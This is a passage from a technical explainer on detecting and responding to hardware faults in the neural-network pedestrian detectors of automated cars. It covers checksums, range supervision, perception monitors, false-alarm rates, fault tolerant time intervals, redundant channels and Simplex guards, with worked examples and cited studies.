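If a fault changes the 50 in C to 58, the second row of C adds up to 101 instead of 93. A similar check on the columns shows that the error is in the second column, so the wrong number is the 58.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the row check takes about 50 million operations, compared with 69 billion multiplications for the product. The actual overhead is higher because the chip must also read the numbers from memory again, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out for language models.

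Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a threshold. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured these differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, and set the threshold to give an estimated one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 errors in the lowest fraction bits.

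The fraction errors would probably do little harm to a detector. *ReaLM* (2025) and *V-ABFT* (2026) both recommend tolerating small errors, because a very strict check would trigger needless recalculation. The missed exponent flips are more worrying. Khosla also cites tests on 15 faulty data-centre computers in which this kind of checksum missed the corruption on 14.

The method may work better in a car that uses 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact, as Khosla notes, so any difference between them indicates a fault.

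A safe comparison must also raise an alarm whenever the difference is infinite or NaN. In Khosla's first analysis, some corrupted results were so large that the difference was no longer finite, and the software counted these cases as normal. This understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points for some groups of exponent flips.

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) lists faults that a check on the product cannot detect. If a weight is already wrong before the multiplication, both ways of calculating the sums use it, so the results agree. Engineers can detect this fault by calculating the row sums of the weights in advance from an intact copy. The check also cannot cover products that the chip never stores in full, as in some fast versions of attention, an operation that relates every part of an image to every other part.

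Vision transformers are a newer type of image network based on attention. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), Xue, Liu and colleagues found that these networks tolerate errors in matrix multiplication better than older ones. They also contain more fragile calculations of other kinds, which matrix checksums do not cover.

### Self-tests with known inputs

A self-test runs a stored input through the hardware and compares the output with a result recorded from a fault-free chip. Suppose the example car replaces one camera frame per second with a test image. This takes 5% of the computing time and reveals a permanent fault within about a second, during which the car travels 13.9 m.

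The test misses transient faults that occur between test images. It also misses faults that the test image does not activate, so the image should contain pedestrians. Comparing the intermediate results as well as the final boxes reveals more faults, and so does rotating through several test images.

Software can also recalculate a checksum of the weights while the car drives. The 12.5 million weights in the earlier calculation occupy 50 MB. Checking all of them at 1 MB per frame takes 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, and the car travels 35 m in that time. The check is therefore useful for detecting faults that persist over a long trip, but too slow to be the only protection during emergency braking.

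### Watchdogs and message checks

A simple watchdog detects a process that has stopped, but not one that keeps resetting the watchdog's timer while its main calculation is stuck. Engineers can detect this fault too by letting the software reset the timer only after it has completed all required steps in the right order. The watchdog can also reject a reset that comes too early, because a detector that finishes after 2 ms instead of 40 ms has probably skipped the neural network. The watchdog needs its own clock, since a fault that slows the processor's clock would otherwise slow the watchdog too.

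A deadline check subtracts an image's capture time from the current time. With a limit of 150 ms, the car in the earlier example would reject the result that arrived 200 ms late.

Messages between computers need a counter and a checksum. The sender increases the counter with every message, so the receiver can recognise lost, repeated and reordered messages. The checksum reveals changed contents, although a randomly corrupted message still matches an 8-bit checksum once in 256 cases and a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion.

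A four-bit counter returns to its starting value after 16 messages. If the car loses exactly 16 frames in a row (0.8 seconds of images), the next counter value looks correct, so the receiver also needs a time limit. If the camera software puts an old picture into a new message, the counter, checksum and time are all valid. The camera should therefore add the counter as close to the image sensor as possible.

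### Checks on images and across sensors

Software can measure an image's brightness, contrast and sharpness before the network uses it. It can also detect frozen images, because sensor noise makes successive images differ slightly even when the car is standing still. Two identical images in a row are therefore suspicious, unless they are completely black or overexposed.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues survey methods for checking perception systems during operation. They consider checks on the input image good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at finding subtle changes such as an unfamiliar kind of object. These checks also cannot detect faults that arise later, inside the network.

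Comparing sensors covers more of the processing chain. The survey describes systems that check a network's output against lidar points, compare a detector's results on images from two cameras, and use a motion sensor to check camera calibration. In the earlier example, a camera that had tipped by half a degree placed a pedestrian at 37 m instead of 30 m. A radar measuring 30 m would expose the error.

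These comparisons work for checking an object's position and shape but are of little use for checking what the object is. A lidar may confirm that something stands in the road, but not that it is a person. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that braking fully for every object a laser detects would make a car nearly unusable.

A monitor can also check whether detections are consistent over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turned a safety rule for a YOLOv4 detector into an automatic monitor. The rule requires the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those. In one drive, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor used less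 than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

In the two drives where the monitor missed the failure, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, which the monitor's rule did not cover. Difficult scenes caused the failures, but the monitor should also respond if a corrupted weight makes a tracked pedestrian disappear from the detector's output. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, however, the monitor has no track to compare and needs information from another sensor.

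### Activation range supervision

Activation range supervision checks the values inside the network. Before release, engineers run the network on many fault-free images and record the smallest and largest activations at selected layers. They then insert a protection layer at each of these points. During driving, it compares every activation with the recorded bounds and replaces those outside them. Two simple replacement rules are common:

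- **Ranger** replaces a value above the upper bound with the upper bound, and one below the lower bound with the lower bound.
- **Clipper** replaces any value outside the bounds with zero.

Suppose a small layer receives the inputs 1, 2 and 0.5. Its first output uses the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 1:

1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The second output is 0.5. On fault-free images, both outputs lay between 0 and 4, so the bounds are 0 and 4. The next layer adds the two outputs and reports a pedestrian if the sum exceeds 1.2. Without a fault, the sum is 2, so the network detects the pedestrian.

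| Fault | First output | Alarm | Sum with Ranger | Sum with Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | No | 2 | 2 |
| Highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 flips | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Yes | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign bit of the weight 0.5 flips | 0.5 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Control fault leaves the output at zero | 0 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the highest exponent bit flips, the network still detects the pedestrian with Ranger, but the sum more than doubles, which could cause a false pedestrian detection in another image. Clipper removes both the enormous value and the real signal, so the network misses the pedestrian, but the alarm still allows the car to respond.

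The other two faults make the pedestrian disappear without triggering an alarm, because 0.5 and 0 are normal values for this layer, although they are wrong for this image. The bounds contain every value that occurred in the recorded images, so they cannot show which value is right for the current one. Many processor faults may go undetected in this way, since about half of the wrong values in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues were zeros.

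#### The 2021 results

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested the method on three image classifiers. They recorded the bounds on 143,000 training images, injected single bit flips into 32-bit numbers and compared the alarms with the resulting misclassifications. In the table, precision is the share of alarms in which the fault changed a correct classification into a wrong one. Recall is the share of such misclassifications that raised an alarm.

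| Classifier | Weight faults: precision / recall | Activation faults: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% / 99.7% | 98.0% / 100% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 82.0% / 100% |
| AlexNet | 100% / 98.9% | 91.3% / 99.4% |

The lower precision for activation faults means that some values went out of bounds without changing the classification.

The researchers also compared replacement rules, including a new one, Backflip, that estimates which bit flipped. If a value exceeds the upper bound by a factor of more than 2⁶⁴, only the highest exponent bit can have flipped. The original value was then below 2, and Backflip replaces the faulty value with zero. If the value exceeds the bound by a smaller factor, Backflip replaces it with 2 or with the upper bound.

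In a harder test, ten faults were injected at once into the sign and exponent bits of the weights. Without protection, the classifiers silently misclassified at least half of the images. Clipper and Backflip reduced that share to about 1% or less, while Ranger was much less effective in two of the three classifiers. Ranger needs the least computation because it uses a single standard operation, while Clipper uses three.

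On traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous confusion caused by weight faults was classifying a pedestrian as a car. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these cases. Activation faults more often led to a pedestrian being classified as background, and the two rules prevented over 91% of the most common dangerous confusions caused by activation faults.

#### Later work

Syed and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits in two transformer-based object detectors and found that the range-supervision methods Ranger and Clipper gave too little protection. These methods normally check only the activation functions, and a fault in the attention blocks can spread across the whole image before it reaches such a check. The researchers added bounds to the linear layers inside these blocks and set NaN and infinity to zero. In the detector DINO-DETR, this reduced the share of images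 with faulty detections to nearly 0% for activation faults and below about 3% for weight faults. The second detector needed a mixture of the Ranger and Clipper replacement rules, which cut faulty detections caused by activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

Another approach builds the limit into the network's activation functions. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares ReLU, which has no upper limit, with two bounded activation functions. Flips of the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 caused errors in about 35% of cases with ReLU and in 15% to 18% with the bounded functions. Most of the remaining errors came from weights between 1 and 2. The flip turns these weights into NaN, which a bounded function does not remove.

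RangeGuard, a method by Ko and colleagues, applies the idea to memory. It divides the possible numbers into ranges and uses the check bits to protect each number's range instead of its individual bits. If a fault moves a number into another range, the memory controller recovers the original range and replaces the number with a typical value from it. In one example, the range from 0 to 2 has the typical value 0.5, so if a fault moves 1.9 out of that range, the controller replaces it with 0.5. With the usual 16 check bits, the method can repair two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers in a 256-bit block.

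RangeGuard has an advantage over Ranger and Clipper because it has access to the range in which the original number lay. But it is designed to ignore errors that leave a number in its original range, and it requires a new memory controller.

Range supervision therefore requires little computation and defends against the largest errors, but it works poorly against smaller ones. It helps least in networks that use 8-bit integers, because that format already prevents very large stored values. Geissler and colleagues' 2023 monitor catches the small shifts in many activations that fixed bounds miss, and it also helps identify the cause.

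### Protecting the most vulnerable modules

Full duplication of a driving computer is expensive, so Wan and colleagues examined which parts of the software need it most. They flipped bits in processors that ran Autoware and recorded how often the final driving command changed. Faults in the last two control modules altered the command in 70.8% and 80.2% of cases. These modules each need less than 0.1 ms of computing time, while the camera detector needs 42.2 ms but tolerates more faults.

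Vulnerability-adaptive protection (VAP) duplicates the hardware only for planning and control. For sensing, perception and localisation, it uses software that checks the results for sudden jumps. The table compares VAP with uniform protection of the whole system. With checkpointing, the computer regularly saves its state and returns to the last good copy after a fault. The extra distance is for the example car at 50 km/h.

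| Protection | Processing delay | Extra distance | Extra computing energy | Faults that changed the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | – | – | 46.5% |
| Checks for sudden jumps | 245 ms | 1.1 m | 33% | 24.2% |
| Every calculation run twice | 347 ms | 2.5 m | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three complete computers | 164 ms | 0 m | 170% | 0% |
| Checkpointing with two computers | 610 ms | 6.2 m | 92% | 0% |
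| VAP | 173 ms | 0.1 m | 4% | 0% |

Checks for sudden jumps worked poorly in the control software because correct commands can also change suddenly. In the final control module, 97.3% of the protection failures were false alarms that led the software to replace or recalculate a correct command. False alarms were rare in the perception software because its results normally change more smoothly.

Wan and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that VAP can satisfy ASIL D. They measured a 0% rate among injected faults rather than a failure rate per hour, and they did not calculate the hardware metrics in ISO 26262. They also injected only brief faults and assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. A stuck bit that damages every camera frame could make perception far more vulnerable than they measured. The general principle is sound, but a pedestrian detector probably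 needs more than a check for sudden jumps.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* later applied the same principle within a single network. Checksums on selected layers of language models recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer. The sensitive layers differ even between tasks of the same network, so engineers would have to identify them separately for a pedestrian detector.

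### Monitors for unreliable model output

Other monitors check for situations in which an intact network is likely to be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues group these monitors by whether they examine the input image, the network's internal values, its output, or data from other sensors. Some check for images unlike the training data, and others check for low confidence or disagreement between networks.

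A network's confidence score alone is a poor indicator of whether its output is correct. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits, with confidence scores between 0.95 and 1. Running the network repeatedly with small random changes gives a better estimate of uncertainty, but the extra runs may take too long in a moving car.

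A network may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing whether monitors catch the network's actual mistakes. They report that published results conflict and that several methods did badly when researchers retested them.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor built from fuzzy rules, which assign conditions to overlapping groups. The monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image quality measures to predict whether a YOLOv5 detector will miss an object. Engineers can read the rules, which helps them define where the detector may operate. The table shows how the monitor and three alternatives performed, as shares of all test images.

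| Monitor | Missed object, alarm | Missed object, no alarm | Alarm without a missed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts driving needlessly, mainly because it rarely raises an alarm at all. It caught about 4% of the images with missed objects, while the random monitor caught about half. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between monitors mean little.

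A second test counted only the detector's failures to spot a stopped car that would lead to a crash. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these failures and raised needless alarms on 3.2% of images. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to testing in conditions where they had already judged the detector reliable. But the detector missed objects in about 40% of those images, which left plenty of room for improvement.

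These monitors cannot replace hardware checks. A bit flip in a model weight does not change the weather or the image brightness, so the fuzzy monitor's inputs stay the same. A monitor that checks confidence may also miss the fault, because a fault can produce false bounding boxes with a confidence of 0.99. If the monitor runs on the damaged chip, the fault may affect it too.

### False alarms

If a monitor wrongly rejects one frame in 100,000, the example car, which processes 20 frames per second, has a false alarm about every 83 minutes. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have 720,000 false alarms daily.

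Real hardware faults are much rarer than false alarms. In the earlier memory calculation, a car without any protection had one harmful bit flip every 2.5 million hours. The monitor would raise about 1.8 million false alarms for each of these flips.

The same problem affects matrix checksums. A detector with 75 convolution layers, such as YOLOv3, performs at least 1,500 matrix multiplications per second if each layer needs one. With Khosla's threshold of one false alarm per million multiplications, the car would have a false alarm about every 11 minutes. Exact comparisons, such as checksums on integer calculations, avoid this problem.

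Requiring alarms in several successive frames reduces the number of false ones. The next table assumes that false alarms in different frames are independent.

| Successive alarms required | Average time between false alarms | Added delay | Added distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 minutes | 0 ms | 0 m |
| 2 | 16 years of nonstop driving | 50 ms | 0.69 m |
| 3 | 1.6 million years | 100 ms | 1.4 m |

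The figures for two and three consecutive alarms are far too optimistic because successive frames are not independent. If half of the false alarms continue into the next frame, the two-frame rule still produces a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. The rule helps even less with a monitor like the one by Salvi and colleagues, which uses weather as an input, because weather barely changes between frames.

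The added delay can also be longer than the table shows. If a real fault triggers the monitor in only two-thirds of frames, two alarms in a row take 3.75 frames on average, compared with 1.5 for a single alarm, a difference of about 113 ms, or 1.6 m. A fault that lasts one frame never triggers the two-frame rule, which is acceptable if the tracker can bridge the gap.

The time available to detect a fault depends on the situation. In the scenario by Salvi and colleagues, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A rule that needs three alarms uses at least three of these 14 frames, and the car still needs time to brake. Engineers can use a sensitive threshold for harmless responses, such as reloading the weights, and a stricter one for emergency braking.

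Small tests cannot show that a false alarm rate is low enough. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but they calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of drives. Demonstrating a rate below one in 100,000 frames with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent frames without a false alarm. At 20 frames per second, that many frames would fill just over four hours of video, but neighbouring frames are too similar to be independent, so the test would have to be much longer.

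### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a driving path or steering command, so it may not produce bounding boxes that software could compare with lidar points or track from frame to frame. Failure is also harder to define because, as Ferreira and colleagues explain, a predicted steering angle always contains some error, and engineers must decide how large an error counts as a failure.

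Error-correcting memory, lockstep processors, matrix checksums, range supervision and watchdogs still work, because they do not depend on the meaning of the output. Software can also reject physically implausible paths. At 50 km/h, a curve with a radius of 64 m causes a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so a sudden request for a much tighter curve is suspicious. However, this check can miss a path that would hit a pedestrian, because such a path can be smooth.

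Some networks produce additional outputs that software can use for checking. In openpilot, software can compare the planned path with the lane lines and cars that the same network detects. This comparison may reveal a fault in layers that produce only one of these outputs. However, a fault in the shared layers can alter all the outputs consistently. For example, the network could miss a car and plan a path through its position, and the comparison would show no conflict.

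A more independent check needs other sensors or a separate algorithm. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft that uses an end-to-end network to taxi and has four monitors, which draw on several sensors, conventional image processing and a test for unfamiliar images. A car could similarly keep a separate pedestrian detector with its own radar and processor. The detector would restore the intermediate detections that the end-to-end design left out, but it would require a second perception system.

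## Responding to a fault in time

An alarm protects a pedestrian only if the car responds while it can still stop. The limit is the fault tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (quoted in Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*).

### The time budget

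In the example car, handling a fault uses up time in three steps:

- **Detection** lasts from the fault to the alarm.
- **Reaction** lasts from the alarm until a countermeasure, such as reloading the weights, has taken effect.
- **Recovery** lasts until the detector again delivers results that can trigger braking.

Engineers often count only the time to detect a fault and the time to react to it, and call the sum the fault handling time interval, as *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) does for attacks on a car's computers. Recovery time also matters because a repaired detector still needs several frames to confirm a pedestrian.

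The example car needs 12.1 m to brake to a stop, which is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration of 8 m/s². The brakes also take 0.3 s to respond, during which the car travels another 4.2 m. It must therefore decide to brake at least 16.3 m before a stationary pedestrian. The car can use the rest of the distance for perception.

| Pedestrian first visible at | Distance left for perception | Time left | Time left after five frames |
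|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23.7 m | 1.7 s | About 1.5 s |
| 20 m | 3.7 m | 0.27 s | About 0.02 s |

The last column assumes that the software needs five frames (0.25 s) to confirm a detection. With a pedestrian at 20 m, this leaves less than half a frame to handle a fault. Cheng and colleagues use a rate of 10 frames per second in an example. At that rate, five frames would take 0.5 s, and even a fault-free car would brake too late.

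The next table shows how fast the car hits the pedestrian if a fault delays the confirmed detection.

| Delay caused by the fault | First visible at 20 m | First visible at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 9 km/h | No collision |
| 0.1 s | 15 km/h | No collision |
| 0.2 s | 23 km/h | No collision |
| 0.5 s | 37 km/h | No collision |
| 1.71 s | 50 km/h | 27 km/h |

The end of the interval is harder to determine than its start. Jones and colleagues observe that engineers can record the moment of a fault exactly but judge subjectively when the hazard begins. The example car would reach a pedestrian 20 m away after 1.44 s, but it can no longer stop in time after 0.27 s. An engineer who used 1.44 s as the end of the interval would accept a response that comes far too late.

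Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, acceleration and conditions such as visibility. Engineers inject a fault, measure the time until the score crosses a threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

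When the pedestrian is 20 m away, only measures that take almost no time can help, such as error-correcting memory or a second detector that is already running. At 40 m, the car can also repeat a calculation or switch to another computer. If the fault occurs on an empty road, the car has more time to respond, provided it detects the fault before anybody steps out.

### Repairing the detector

The right response also depends on how long the fault lasts. The times in the table are for the example car and are based on assumptions explained below.

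| Response | Faults it suits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame and predict | Lost frame, brief error in an activation | Almost none |
| Recompute | Brief error in a calculation | Up to 50 ms |
| Reload the weights | Flipped bit in a weight | About 50 ms |
| Restart the process | Crash, hang, memory leak, NaN in the tracker | Up to a few seconds |
| Switch to a second channel | Permanent fault in one computer | Up to 200 ms |
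| Reduce speed or function | Lost sensor, overheating chip | A few seconds |
| Hand over to the driver | Lasting fault with no immediate danger | Often more than 1.8 s |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | Fault that prevents safe driving | 7 s or more |

**Discarding a frame** works only if the tracker is already following the pedestrian, not if the person has just come into view. Even then, the tracker's predictions soon become unreliable. If a pedestrian at the kerb starts walking at 1.5 m/s just after the last valid frame, the predicted position is wrong by 0.2 m after three frames but by 1.5 m after 20, when the person may already be in front of the car. The software therefore needs a strict limit on how long it predicts without new images.

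The software also must not wait indefinitely for missing data. *Maxwait* (2026) describes an emergency braking program that combines lidar and radar. The basic version starts each calculation when sensor data arrives, while the improved version starts it on a timer and waits for late data only up to a fixed limit. After that limit, the program can brake on lidar data alone or call a fault handler. This works even if the whole network fails, as long as the braking computer still runs.

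Recomputing a frame delays the next one. If the network takes 45 of the 50 ms between frames, repeating a calculation means skipping a new image or letting images queue up. For a pedestrian detector, it is usually better to process the new image, which takes just as long and shows the current scene.

Reloading the weights in the example car means copying 50 MB, which takes 50 ms at an assumed 1 GB per second. The software should check the stored copy first, because loading a corrupted copy would do harm. It must also avoid replacing weights during a calculation, which would mix old and new values. If the alarm returns after the reload, a memory cell may be stuck, in which case further reloads would only waste time.

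**Restarting a process** is much slower. In *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, starting a replacement software container in response to an attack took up to 1.71 s. The example car would travel 23.8 m in that time, and a restarted tracker would have to find every pedestrian again. A restart is therefore dangerous near pedestrians unless another detector takes over. The number of restarts also needs a limit, because if the process keeps crashing, the car may drive on with a detector that hardly ever works.

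### Switching to a second channel

A car with two complete processing channels can keep driving after one of them fails. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) describes such a design at BMW. Each channel has its own sensors, driving software, brakes and steering. Only the main channel controls the engine, because losing engine power is safe, unlike losing the brakes.

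The switch works as follows:

1. After start-up checks, all modules report that they are ready. The main channel becomes active, and the other stays ready.
2. If a module detects its own failure, it becomes passive. The other modules respond to this signal, or to its silence if it has failed completely.
3. They shut down the failed channel and activate the working one within 200 ms.
4. The car asks the driver to take over and slows down if the driver does not respond.

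The switching logic must meet ASIL D, because choosing the wrong channel would leave nobody in control. The backup channel needs only ASIL B, since the car slows down while using it. Some safety goals in the design, including preventing the system from being switched off by mistake, have a fault tolerant time interval of 0 ms. Engineers have to prevent violations of these goals, because no response would come in time.

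Schmid and colleagues checked the logic with model checking, a method that searches the possible states of a mathematical model for violations of a rule. They found failures that other analyses would have missed. The model covers only the combinations of failures within the scope of ISO 26262, and an undetected failure can still cause a loss of control.

Even if switching to the backup took only 200 ms, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at 20 m at a speed of about 23 km/h. The backup must therefore process images all the time. It should also be able to request braking without waiting for the switch.

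### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that engineers use the terms for these responses inconsistently. Most call a system fail-operational if it keeps its function after a fault, fail-degraded if it continues with reduced performance, and fail-safe if it moves to a safe state. A fail-silent system stops sending output. Stopping output is acceptable for the example car's detector if a driver is in control and receives a warning, but it would leave a driverless car unable to detect its surroundings.

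Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* describes switching off or resetting, which the driver makes possible, as the most common response to a failure in vehicles at the time.

**Reducing speed** increases the time available for every later response. At 30 km/h, the example car travels 2.5 m during the brake delay and needs another 4.3 m to brake. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 20 m, this leaves about 1.6 s for perception, compared with 0.27 s at 50 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.8 s, so the car must start slowing before the danger appears. A very slow car can be a hazard on a motorway. In a car with only emergency braking, the driver chooses the speed, and the system can do little more than warn the driver or limit its own function.

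HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends listing the equipment that must work in each driving mode. If the radar fails, for example, a vehicle might continue on quiet roads at low speed. Where such backup modes are possible, the report recommends them over stopping.

**Handing over to the driver** takes too long in an emergency. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), which tested openpilot, uses 1.8 s as the average driver's reaction time. That is more than the 1.7 s available for a pedestrian at 40 m. The study found that the average time from first alert to hazard was always longer than 1.8 s and concluded that drivers should have enough time. But this compares two averages, so a slow driver may react too late to a fast-developing hazard. Zhao and colleagues measured an average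 of only 1.3 s for one group of openpilot faults.

**Sudden braking** when the detector fails endangers the traffic behind. Suppose another car follows 15 m behind the example car at the same speed, and its driver needs 1.8 s to react. If the example car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 1.7 s, before the driver behind has touched the brake. The car behind then hits it at about 46 km/h. If the example car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 4 m.

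*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the two dangers separately, with one metric for the speed lost unnecessarily to false detections and another for the hardest braking that a missed object makes necessary. If the example car confirms the pedestrian at 20 m after five frames, it must brake at 7.8 m/s². If it needs ten more frames, it must brake at about 18 m/s², far beyond what ordinary tyres allow. Comparing the two metrics can help engineers decide how readily the car should brake after an uncertain alarm.

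Reaching a minimal risk condition means choosing where to stop. HORIBA MIRA lists the current lane, the roadside, a designated safe area and the depot as possible places. Stopping in the lane can be acceptable if others can pass safely and recovery is quick, but it is unacceptable if it forces other drivers into the path of oncoming traffic. The manufacturer should therefore judge each type of stop for the roads where the vehicle will operate.

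Stopping can be dangerous, as an event in the Chinese city of Wuhan shows. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, at least 100 of the company's driverless taxis stopped in live traffic on 31 March 2026, some on elevated roads. Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded for nearly two hours. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened.

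That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that police had provisionally blamed a system failure and that Baidu had not published the specific cause. If the cars did respond as programmed, that response was the main hazard. A car whose own sensors and computers still work should be able to leave the traffic lane without help from the cloud.

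### Simplex: a simple guard for a learned component

The responses described so far require an alarm that something has gone wrong. A Simplex design, an idea from the computer scientist Lui Sha, instead checks whether the learned component's decision is safe, whatever the cause of an error. A complex, high-performance component normally controls the system, and a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, takes over if the system approaches an unsafe state.

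Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied this idea to obstacle detection. A neural network drives, while a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in lidar data. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, it would detect anything at least 0.6 m tall at 40 m. The distance at which detection is certain also determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

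If the network misses an obstacle, the guard brakes the car to a full stop, whether the cause was a person's dark coat or a corrupted network weight. But the guard can't distinguish a harmless object beside the road from one in the car's path, so it often stops the car unnecessarily.

#### What the guard may learn from the network

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the two components exchange information. In one direction, the guard sends the positions of missed obstacles to the driving software and requests a new plan. The guard accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. Every resulting action is safe if the check is sound, the car starts in a state from which it can still stop, and the guard operates within its verified limits.

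A guard that relies on a faulty network may fail with it. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another. Whether the obstacle detector's guard may use another function's learned output depends on the arrows between that function and the detector.

| Learned function | Connection to the obstacle detector | May the guard use it? |
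|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | No path in either direction | Yes |
| Image preparation | Its output feeds the detector | No, because one fault could mislead both |
| Route planning | It uses the detector's output | Excluded, because it would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

Lane detection allows the guard to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignore the rest. The guarantee still holds if obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues consider this dependence reasonable because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like one with faulty brakes.

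If both functions fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car's final action unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the guard. The probability of an unsafe action is then

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a guard,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

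With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, these probabilities are 55%, 10% and 19%.

#### Results and limits

Bansal and colleagues tested the guard in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design and scenario. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
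|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Each test with an obstacle in the lane ended once the car had stopped, so neither guarded car completed the route. The researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car changed lanes early enough to complete 29 of 39 runs (74%). They have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

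The improvement from one completed route to seven is substantial, and the safety argument depends on a proof rather than on ten runs. However, the proof assumes stationary obstacles and fault-free sensors, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road or a frozen lidar scan. The simulated lidar also delivered only two scans per second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 m between scans, more than the 3.7 m available for a pedestrian first visible at 20 m.

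The independence condition may also fail when the cause is a hardware fault. In the CARLA tests, a single end-to-end network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs. If these outputs share layers, one corrupted weight can make both wrong, even though neither depends on the other, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Engineers who use this design should therefore inject faults into the shared layers and count how often both outputs fail together.

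### Redundancy and common causes

A second channel or guard helps only if it does not fail together with the first. ISO defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause. If the elements also fail in the same manner, the failure is a common-mode failure, which lockstep processors cannot detect.

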